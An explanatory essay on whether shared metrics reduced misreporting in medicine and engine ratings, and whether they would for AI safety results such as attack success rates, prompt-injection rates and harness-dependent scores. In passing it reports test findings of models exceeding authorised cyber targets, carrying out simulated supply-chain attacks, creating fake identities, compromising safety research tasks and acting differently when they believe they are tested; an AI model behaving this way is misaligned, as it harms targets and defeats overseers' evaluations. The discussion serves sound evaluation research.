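# Did shared vocabularies in medicine and engineering reduce misreporting, and would shared metrics do so for AI safety results?

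## What can a shared vocabulary change in a reported result?

A shared vocabulary is a set of terms with fixed meanings that everyone who reports in a field uses. Medicine and engineering have many, such as those for clinical trial outcomes and engine power. Some researchers want one for the safety testing of artificial intelligence (AI). Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, proposed common definitions because AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists meant different things by "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment". In early 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, wrote in a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were still "only beginning to emerge". Supporters hope a shared vocabulary will make communication easier and also make it harder for a company to present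 its numbers as better than they are, since everyone's numbers would mean the same thing.

An AI evaluation is a test in which the tester gives a model an input and applies a rule to score the output. This is roughly the definition in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Safety evaluations measure abilities or behaviour that could lead to harm, and they can have different aims. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates tests of the most a model can do before its developer adds guardrails from tests of what it will still do afterwards. The same model can score high on the first kind of test and low on the second.

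Scores also depend on the harness and on elicitation. The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, then records and scores what it does. Elicitation is the work testers do on prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. Testers who do too little of it may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of this error. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

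Developers publish their results in a system card, which comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, everyday harmful requests and the model's behavior as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The two cards cover many of the same topics but use different labels. Anthropic grades biological capability as CB-1 or CB-2, while OpenAI grades it as High or Critical.

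Companies publish safety results partly because the law requires it. SB 53, a California law of September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires developers of the largest models with revenues above $500 million a year to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the results, when they release a new model. They can do this in a system card. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, and describes the approach as companies disclosing and government bodies checking. Safety results also help to sell the product, much as horsepower helps to sell cars. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and cited the company's own test, in which an older model running without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised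 target 48% of the time and the new model never did.

### Five things that "standardisation" can mean

The rated power of a car engine shows how much room for choice remains after each kind of agreement.

Car makers all mean the same unit by "horsepower", but an engine's output changes with its speed, so the same engine can have more than one correct horsepower figure. In 2005 WardsAuto, a trade publication, reported General Motors' figures for the LS7, a new Corvette engine, as 505 horsepower at 6,300 revolutions per minute and 470 pound-feet of torque (turning force) at 4,800. Horsepower is torque in pound-feet times revolutions per minute, divided by 5,252, so the LS7 makes about 430 horsepower at 4,800 revolutions per minute.

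A metric definition is the exact rule for turning observations into a reported number. It specifies what the reporter counts, over what total, and within what time or number of attempts. A definition of engine power, for example, might specify the highest point of the power curve, but it also has to specify which equipment counts as part of the engine. SAE International, the engineering society that writes the American standards, recognises two definitions. Net power is the output of the engine as installed in the vehicle, while gross power is measured without much of the equipment that the vehicle adds. Under SAE International's *Engine Power Test Code* (2021), a maker may certify either.

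Even if every maker reports peak net power, the test protocol (the conditions of the test) can still vary. WardsAuto reported that some makers used loopholes in an older version of the net-power standard, J1349, to get ratings in near-ideal conditions that drivers were unlikely to meet. A 2004 revision closed these loopholes, for example by requiring testers to leave the power-steering pump attached, which usually lowered the rating by a couple of horsepower. The current version is SAE International's *Engine Power Test Code* (2025). Where its wording is open to interpretation, testers must aim for typical performance rather than the best possible, and they may not bias the tolerances of parts to suit the test.

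A maker can accept all of this and still choose which numbers to publish. Reporting rules limit that choice by specifying what a reporter must publish, including unfavourable results and changes of plan. The rule for engines was narrow because certification is voluntary, and only a maker that advertises its power as "Certified" has to follow the certification procedure. WardsAuto expected most makers to keep publishing the old ratings of existing engines wherever they could. The scheme also allowed a maker to certify only its best-performing engines.

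The last level is verification, a check by someone other than the party that benefits from the result. Here it meant a qualified witness at the test. David Lancaster, the General Motors engineer who chaired the committee behind the revision, presented the witness as the way to get people to adhere to the test. General Motors signed up for witnessed testing. Ford rated its 2006 engines by the revised test but declined the witness because it was confident in its internal process.

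A witness can confirm how much power an engine made under given conditions, but not that the figure is the one a buyer needs. That depends on what measurement specialists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property people think it measures. Lancaster himself said that the original standard had never guaranteed customers a representative number.

AI results have the same five layers, and most of them leave more room for variation. Even careful writers use different terms for the same thing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a set of tasks an "evaluation", Anthropic calls it an "evaluation suite", and others call it a "benchmark".

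The same observations can support opposite headlines, depending on how a metric is defined. If a model solves a task in 75% of attempts, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds, called pass@k (here with k = 3), is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, called pass^k, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed, can also vary with the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one outside tester's results, states beside its weapons-test score that it is the chance of a break within one attempt. If that chance is 5% and the attempts are independent, an attacker succeeds about 40% of the time with ten attempts and almost always with a hundred, and a developer could truthfully report any of these three figures.

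Protocols are harder to standardize for models than for engines. The Network advises always keeping scoring comparable, but not necessarily prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. If the aim is to measure the most each model can do, prompts tuned to each may give a fairer comparison than identical ones. Safeguard settings matter at least as much. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, tested several variants with the same underlying model. An early variant, with its system-level filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while every variant with production safeguards refused them all. SecureBio reported the gap, and OpenAI responded by supplying an updated variant that refused every request.

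SB 53 is mostly a reporting rule. Large developers must summarise the assessments they carried out under their own published frameworks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law prescribes no metric or protocol for those assessments, so two developers can comply fully and still report results that nobody can compare.

### Inconsistent, flattering and false reporting

Misreporting can be inconsistent, flattering or false, and each kind calls for a different remedy. Inconsistent reporting uses the same name for results that come from different definitions or protocols, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. For example, one brochure lists gross horsepower and another lists net, but both call it "horsepower". In flattering reporting, someone chooses among permitted definitions, conditions or results to look better, as when a car maker tests in ideal conditions because the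 rules allow it. False reporting breaks the stated definition or describes a result that did not occur, as when a car maker removes a pump that the rules require and still cites the standard.

| Level | Inconsistent reporting | Flattering reporting | False reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Clears up confusion over words; numbers may still differ | Little effect | Little effect |
| Metric definitions | Remove differences in what reporters count | Remove the choice of a kinder definition | Make a breach recognisable |
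| Test protocols | Remove differences in conditions | Remove the choice of kinder conditions | Make a breach recognisable |
| Reporting rules | Bring differences into view, if reporters must disclose their methods | Limit the omission of bad results | Deter, if a penalty follows |
| Verification | Catches accidental departures | Little effect on choices that the rules permit | Detects and deters |

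These effects may not hold in practice, because a reporter who loses one choice may make more use of another. A car maker that can no longer choose its test conditions can still choose which engines to certify, and an AI developer that must use a shared definition of attack success rate can still choose which attacks to try.

Tightening a standard can also turn a flattering report into a false one. Testing without the power-steering pump exploited a loophole before the 2004 revision, but a maker that did so afterwards and cited the new standard was breaking it. If some makers carry on as before, a stricter definition can therefore reduce flattering reporting while increasing false reporting, and without verification nobody would notice the increase.

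SB 53 forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that chose the most favorable of several accepted definitions could probably claim this exemption. If there were a single agreed definition, a developer that used a more favorable one would have a weaker claim.

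### What would count as evidence

Agreement between reporters is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that their figures are honest. If every maker overstated its engine ratings by 5%, the ratings would be comparable but all wrong. To show that misreporting fell, a researcher needs an independent estimate of the true value, such as a retest by an outsider, and has to check whether published figures moved closer to it.

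The simplest design compares reports before and after a field adopts a standard, but other things change over the same period. Engines and instruments improve from year to year, so ratings can rise or become more accurate without a standard. The standard may also change the rating directly. If a rating drops by two horsepower because the pump is now attached, that does not prove the maker has become more candid. Reforms also tend to come together; the revised engine test and the witness came within a year of each other. In AI, anyone who finds system cards more alike in 2027 than in 2025 will have to separate the effect of common terms from that of regulation under SB 53.

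Comparing adopters with non-adopters addresses part of this problem. Suppose that adopters of a standard overstated power by 8% before it and by 3% after, while non-adopters went from 6% to 4%. Adopters improved by five points and non-adopters by two, so the standard accounts for three points if both groups would otherwise have improved equally. That assumption may not hold, because firms that volunteer for scrutiny may be the ones that were already careful or that have a product likely to do well. General Motors, whose own engineer chaired the committee, also had the first certified engine. It is also not always clear who counts as a non-adopter. Ford used the revised test without the witness, so comparing the two companies would help measure the value of the witness but would provide little evidence about the value of the test.

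Researchers can also re-score old results under the new definition. Retesting the same engine under the new rules, for example, keeps general progress out of the comparison. If all makers' ratings fall by a similar amount, the old definition was loose but treated them alike. Large drops for some makers and none for others would suggest that the first group had been using the looseness to their advantage. For AI models, some of this work needs no new test if the evaluators kept full logs with the model version and settings, as the Network advises, because someone else can apply a new scoring rule to the old answers. But the logs don't show how the model would have answered with a better prompt or different safeguards. Re-scoring also can't show how people would change their behaviour in response to the new rule, because those who produced the old results did not know the rule and could not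 adapt to it.

No single study design is enough. The most convincing study would re-score old results, compare adopters with similar non-adopters, and judge both against an outside measurement. Few fields have planned their reforms with such a study in mind, so the evidence from medicine and engineering is uneven. The question is whether published results came closer to what an independent tester would have found once a field had fixed its terms and measures, and whether any improvement came from the vocabulary or from the protocols, reporting rules and checks introduced with it.

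## How much do AI developers' safety results differ in meaning today?

How much a shared vocabulary could improve the reporting of AI results depends on how much those results differ in meaning now. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured these differences for AI tests of all kinds, including safety tests. Their audit, built around a reporting format they were proposing, covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations by June 2026.

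### An audit of 102,000 results

The team collected results from public leaderboards, common testing software and volunteers. Sources often use different names for the same thing, so the team's software first had to match names such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which refer to one model. The team then grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each record held enough information for someone else to rerun the test.

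Most records had to include only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, also had to include the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Yet 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required item, and every agent combination lacked both the plan and the limits. The public record usually includes the score but not the test protocol.

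Developers left out more than third parties did. The audit had results from both the model's developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in 0.0%. Both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, so the gap can't be due merely to developers choosing tests that are harder to document. The gap doesn't show intent, because a field may be empty if the developer withheld the setting, if nobody recorded it, or if it is in a document that the collection software did not read.

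Missing settings would matter less if someone else had run the same test and got the same score, but this is rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. The audit found 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a 0-to-100 scale. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across sources. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%.

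The 94 groups are 51.9% of the 181, but Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for disagreement. Of the about 900 pairs that more than one party had reported, 7.2% had a divergent score. For most of these pairs, the auditors apparently had no metric on which to compare the scores.

Some of the disagreements may not be real. In a hand-checked sample, the name-matching software matched only 77.4% of benchmarks correctly, and it could create a false disagreement by treating two tests as one. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. A model that has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right can easily score 76 on one run and 84 on the next. Disagreements that come from different set-ups under the same name are inconsistent reporting. The audit did not examine whether anyone had chosen a set-up to make their results look better.

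Safety benchmarks did better than others on independent reporting. Developers were the only reporters in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. This may be partly because the audit drew heavily on public benchmarks, which outsiders can run. Some safety figures in system cards come from a developer's attacks on its own model, which outsiders usually can't repeat.

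### What an attack success rate leaves open

Many of those figures are attack success rates, which depend on how many attempts the tester allows. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18.3% in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 86.7% in a hundred. The single-attempt rate is useful to someone worried about one malicious email, and the hundred-attempt rate to someone who expects an attacker to keep trying.

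Even when a system card states the number of attempts, readers can use its success rate to calculate the rate for a different number only if the attempts are independent, and in practice they may be far from it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one setting without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth attempt and practically 100% long before the 200th. Presumably nearly every attack failed on some tasks, while attacks on others succeeded quickly. A developer that tests only single attempts therefore can't calculate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

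The reported success rate also depends on the denominator. If a test has 100 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and 20 attempts succeed in all, the attackers succeeded in 2% of attempts. The share of scenarios they broke could be anywhere from 2%, if all the successes came in two scenarios, to 20%, if each came in a different one. If the tester leaves out 200 attempts in which the model never opened the document containing the attack, the rate per attempt becomes 20 out of 800, or 2.5%.

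Results also depend on what counts as harm. In a test of 1,000 attempts, a strict rule might count only the 20 in which the model finished the harmful task. A looser rule might also count another 40 in which it started the task and then stopped, which would raise the rate from 2% to 6% with no change in the model's behaviour.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) scored one set of model outputs with eight evaluators, which are methods for deciding whether an answer is harmful. The attack success rate changed with the evaluator and with the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful. In one comparison, these choices also changed which model appeared more robust. The researchers also reviewed 76 papers and found that authors often took their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or prompt without stating them. The experiment used only two models, two attacks and one set of English prompts,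 so it shows that a ranking can flip but not how often this happens.

Other safety figures also depend on cutoffs. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief in 43% of audit transcripts. That figure counts the transcripts that a judge scored at 6 or higher out of 10, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

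In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) used measurement theory, which deals with when a number represents the property of interest, to work out when attack success rates can be used to compare systems. They concluded that comparisons rarely meet the necessary conditions. A shared definition would remove some of the obstacles, such as different numbers of attempts, but a developer that tested with weaker attackers would still get a lower rate.

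Small samples are a further problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers attacks that rarely succeed, repeats a general warning that small evaluations have wide margins of error. For example, if none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate all 100 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 0% success rate for a model that an attacker with ten tries would break about 26% of the time.

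### Prompt injection in two companies' system cards

In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to get a model to follow malicious instructions instead of legitimate ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish success rates for these attacks, but they divide the problem differently.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions are in material that reaches the model through a tool, such as an email or a web page. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from an August 2026 update. The version called Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to find them, and against 3.77% of indirect attacks on average. The second rate is about 75 times the first,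 so "prompt injection success rate" means little even within this one card unless the reader knows the type of attack.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks results down by the kind of agent, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat reported a rate of 0% in a coding setting. In another setting, the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

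| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main division | Whether the attack comes from the user or through a tool | The kind of agent under attack |
| What the percentage counts | Successful attempts across OpenAI's test environments | Success on the first attempt, or by a later one |
| Rates | About 0.05% for direct attacks, 3.77% for indirect | 0% in a coding setting; in another, 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards |

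OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over several environments, while Anthropic's 17.8% comes from a single setting, so the two figures don't establish that OpenAI's model was nearly five times as resistant, as a buyer comparing them might conclude. Using Anthropic's coding figure instead would reverse the ranking. Each company also ran its own tests, so the two models may not have faced equally strong attacks. The reporting is inconsistent, but there is no sign that either company chose its definition to look better. Anthropic arguably made itself look worse by publishing the rate after 200 attempts.

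More recent cards still cover prompt injection but place it in different chapters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts it in the chapter on robustness, next to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 appears to put it in the chapter on agentic safety, judging from the section numbers in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

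Comparing safety rates by model name can mislead readers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If a safeguard affects a test, the rate for one product doesn't apply to the other. Comparisons between companies therefore have to match the safeguards as well as the models.

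An outside benchmark removes some of these differences, but a developer still decides which results to emphasise. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5, an earlier version, Anthropic described the model's resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of two older models. Mythos 5 scored between those two on safety tests for coding and computer use, and got the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

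Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, wrote in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card disclosed declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They describe the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injection than before. They also cite a finding in the card, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

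Both accounts of prompt injection could be accurate, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. If the researchers are right about the emphasis, the summary is flattering but not false, because the card itself contains the unfavourable results. The researchers also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

### One benchmark, two harnesses

Running the same model on the same tasks under two test protocols shows the effect of the protocol most clearly. ARC Prize did this with its capability benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions.

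ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

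The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,100. Across all the runs that ARC Prize compared, the adapter was about 3.66 times faster.

Elicitation also affected the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort setting, and from 96.7% to 99.9% across all settings with the adapter. ARC Prize therefore had twelve results for one model on one benchmark, and the highest was more than five times the lowest.

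OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness understated what its models could do. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it had been puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. The two settings retain the model's reasoning and condense long conversations.

According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with features built for that model. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately and labels the harness for each.

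Neither score is misreported when labeled this way. The scores would be inconsistent without the labels, because a reader might compare one company's adapter score with another's standard score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI relied on the 99.9% figure when it launched GPT-6 Astra. This was flattering because OpenAI chose the more favorable of two permitted conditions, though that figure may be more relevant to customers who use the same features.

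On tests of dangerous skills, developers are instead tempted to report low scores, for example to show that a model can't help with a cyberattack. If ARC-AGI-3 measured such a skill, the standard harness would give the more reassuring result, and a developer could report it while truthfully saying that every model was tested with the same harness. Readers would need to know how much the model improved with better tools before they could treat the low score as evidence of safety.

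### When two testers rank the same models differently

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra presented the model as much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within authorised targets. AISI tested similar behaviour and got the opposite ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reports asking the models to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. These included supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software that the target depends on.

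AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block unsanctioned cyber activity because it wanted to see what the model would attempt without them, so its rates don't show how often such attacks would get through in the released product. The difference in rankings could also come from the scenarios, or from what each tester counted as going too far. Neither result refutes the other, but they are inconsistent if both go by a name such as "staying within authorised limits". The headline rates alone don't show which test better predicts the models' behaviour in real use.

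The security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the announcement also omitted independent findings that made the model look less well behaved, including simulated supply-chain attacks and the creation of fake identities. OpenAI did include those findings in the system card, so anyone who read the card could correct the flattering impression the announcement gave.

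A clear case of false reporting is harder to find. The Next Web reported that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The revisions alone don't show whether the original figures departed from a stated definition, contained honest mistakes or came from a method that OpenAI later changed. To tell which, an outsider would need to know the definition and protocol behind both the old and the new figures.

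## Did common outcome lists and reporting checklists make medical trials more honest?

To find out why an AI developer revised a published figure, an outsider would need to know what the developer originally planned to measure. For clinical trials, that information often exists because researchers write a protocol before the trial begins, and many also enter the plan in a public registry. Other researchers have compared published trials with those plans.

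An outcome is something a trial measures to find out whether a treatment works, such as pain after three months or death within a year. Researchers usually name a primary outcome, which they consider the most important, and several secondary ones. Measuring many outcomes can let researchers make a treatment look better than it is. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one outcome by luck. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The researchers can then present that outcome as the one they were interested in all along. This is called outcome switching, which means reporting outcomes other than those specified before the trial began, without saying so.

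Medicine has tried to limit this freedom with lists of outcomes that every trial should measure, checklists of what every report should describe, and registries where researchers name their outcomes before they have results.

### A common list for rheumatoid arthritis

In the 1980s, American trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis measured different outcomes from European ones, and few trials anywhere included the patients' own reports. In 1994 the World Health Organization and the International League of Associations for Rheumatology approved a core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of outcomes that all trials for a given disease should measure and report. The list had seven items: tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical disability, the patient's overall assessment, the doctor's overall assessment, and blood markers of inflammation. Trials that lasted a year or more were also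 supposed to include joint X-rays.

Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, checked 350 trials to see whether researchers had adopted the list. The table shows how many of the trials shorter than a year measured all seven outcomes.

| Treatment | Published up to 1994 | Published after 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-modifying drugs | 9 of 33 | 17 of 20 |
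| Symptom-modifying drugs | 2 of 50 | 5 of 17 |
| Biologic drugs | None in the sample | 26 of 28 |
| Alternative therapies | 2 of 13 | 7 of 8 |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 47 | 1 of 27 |

For disease-modifying drugs, which slow the disease itself, the share rose from 27% to 85%. It rose less in longer trials of these drugs, from 3 of 12 to 9 of 17, partly because X-rays are expensive to take and read. The average number of clinical outcomes per trial stayed between six and seven after 1990, so researchers were converging on the same outcomes rather than just measuring more. Rehabilitation trials hardly changed. The list was designed for drug trials, and many people who ran trials of other treatments were not rheumatologists.

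Drug regulators may have caused part of the rise. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on rheumatoid arthritis trials in 1996 and finalised it in 1999, and the European regulator adopted its own in 1998. The share of trials with the full set began to climb shortly afterwards. Companies seeking drug approval have a strong reason to measure what regulators expect, even if they don't care about a professional society's list. Rehabilitation programmes don't need that kind of approval, so the lack of change there also fits this explanation. But the regulators had drawn on advice from the organisations behind the list, so the list may have influenced trials through them.

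Kirkham and colleagues also surveyed researchers. Of those they could reach who had run drug trials after 1994, half (38) replied. Of the 25 who had measured the full set of outcomes, 24 knew about the list when they designed their trial, and 21 said it had directly influenced their choice. Of the 13 who had not measured the full set, nine had never heard of the list at that stage. These answers suggest that the list had some effect of its own, though researchers who followed it may be inclined to credit it afterwards, and they could have learned of it through the regulators' guidance.

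A trial can measure an outcome and still report it dishonestly. When a trial combined several outcomes into a single score, Kirkham and colleagues counted it as having measured every component, even if the published paper gave only the total. They accepted a broad range of instruments for each outcome, so two trials that both measured pain might have used different scales. They also didn't compare the published results with the trials' protocols. Their study is therefore good evidence that drug trials became more consistent, but they didn't test whether flattering reporting declined.

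A core outcome set could plausibly reduce misreporting, because readers who know that a trial should report swollen joints will notice when a paper leaves them out. But researchers can still choose which outcome to emphasize. If the seven outcomes were independent, a useless drug would have about a 30% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them. The real chance is lower because pain, swelling and disability tend to go together, but the list alone doesn't remove the temptation to emphasize whichever result looks best.

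Most other fields have not matched rheumatoid arthritis even on consistency. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched for studies of the uptake of 337 core outcome sets and found them for only 17. The share of trials that measured the full set ranged from 0% for chronic gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. In the gout study, three of the nine recommended outcomes did not appear in any of the 30 trials. Eleven sets had figures for full uptake, and for eight of them at least one study found uptake of 20% or less.

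Newer sets have also had mixed results. *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* (Shorey, Williamson and Dodd, 2025) examined trial registry entries for two diseases whose sets date from 2018. For hidradenitis suppurativa, a skin disease, 12 of 19 later trials planned to measure all six outcomes. For bronchiectasis, a lung disease, none of 24 trials planned to measure all 18 outcomes, and only one planned to measure all five that the set's developers had marked as priorities. Longer lists are harder to follow, but length can't be the whole explanation, since Hughes and colleagues found that only 3% of trials measured the single outcome in another set. Shorey and colleagues point out that hidradenitis suppurativa, like rheumatology, has an international group working on standard measurement tools, while bronchiectasis has none.

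A core outcome set can therefore make trials much more consistent if researchers know about it and agree on how to measure each item, and perhaps if a regulator expects them to use it. These studies did not test whether it makes researchers less likely to report their results in a flattering way.

### A checklist for trial reports

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a trial report should contain. An international group of researchers and journal editors published it in 1996 and has revised it several times. It covers, for example, how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and how many patients dropped out. It leaves researchers free to choose their outcomes, although *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for the latest version, advises them to state whether those outcomes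 belong to a core outcome set. The 2010 version also let researchers change outcomes after the trial began, but required them to report any changes and give reasons.

Hundreds of journals endorse the CONSORT reporting checklist. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to find out whether endorsement led to more complete reporting. They used 27 measures: the 22 items in the 2001 checklist, four more detailed items on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment), and a total score. Trials in endorsing journals did better than those in other journals on 25 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

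One of the largest differences was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor could steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe their concealment method adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). They were also about 60% more likely to explain how the sample size was chosen and how the random sequence was generated. The other two significant differences were a small one in how well papers explained the background to the trial and one in the total score.

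None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had better editors or more careful authors, whose papers would have been more complete without it. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, and they could not tell whether editors checked that authors had followed it. Three of the review's five authors disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT.

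A complete report can also be dishonest. For example, a paper can fully describe its random sequence and still present a switched outcome as the planned one. The checklist item on outcomes, which is closest to this problem, was not among the five measures that improved significantly.

### What happened when outsiders checked

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how well five prominent medical journals, all on CONSORT's own list of endorsers, kept to the rule on outcomes. The team examined every trial the journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the paper with those in a protocol dated before the trial began, or in a registry entry if there was no such protocol. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. The team wrote to the journal about every trial that had undeclared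 discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials with discrepancies | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

Eighty-seven percent of the trials broke the rule. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Authors also added 365 unplanned outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. They declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they added.

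The 87% figure includes minor breaches, because a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to count. A smaller share, 13 of the 67 trials (19%), left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues did not try to establish motives or calculate how often the changes made a treatment look better. They also examined only endorsing journals, and other journals might have done worse, so their study can't show that endorsement had no effect.

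The editors' replies help explain why endorsement had so little effect. Although the *New England Journal of Medicine* was listed as an endorser, its editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to include, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol and registry entry themselves. That comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

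*JAMA* told the team that it would not ordinarily consider letters that only noted discrepancies with a trial's registration, and that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the registries' managers. Both journals also said they lacked space to print every planned outcome. *JAMA* added that authors need not report every secondary outcome in a single paper, which is fair, since some may appear in later papers. Lack of space is a weaker excuse when a paper reports several unplanned outcomes.

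The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* raised a more serious objection: planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, registry entries are often vague or out of date, and pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They reviewed the documents for one disputed trial and found nothing that would change its interpretation. They may have been right about that trial, but CONSORT already permits researchers to replace a bad outcome if they declare it, so the argument doesn't explain why authors didn't declare the changes. The editors also described the team's method as a simple check for matching words. Goldacre and colleagues deny this, saying they read each paper in full and accepted different wording.

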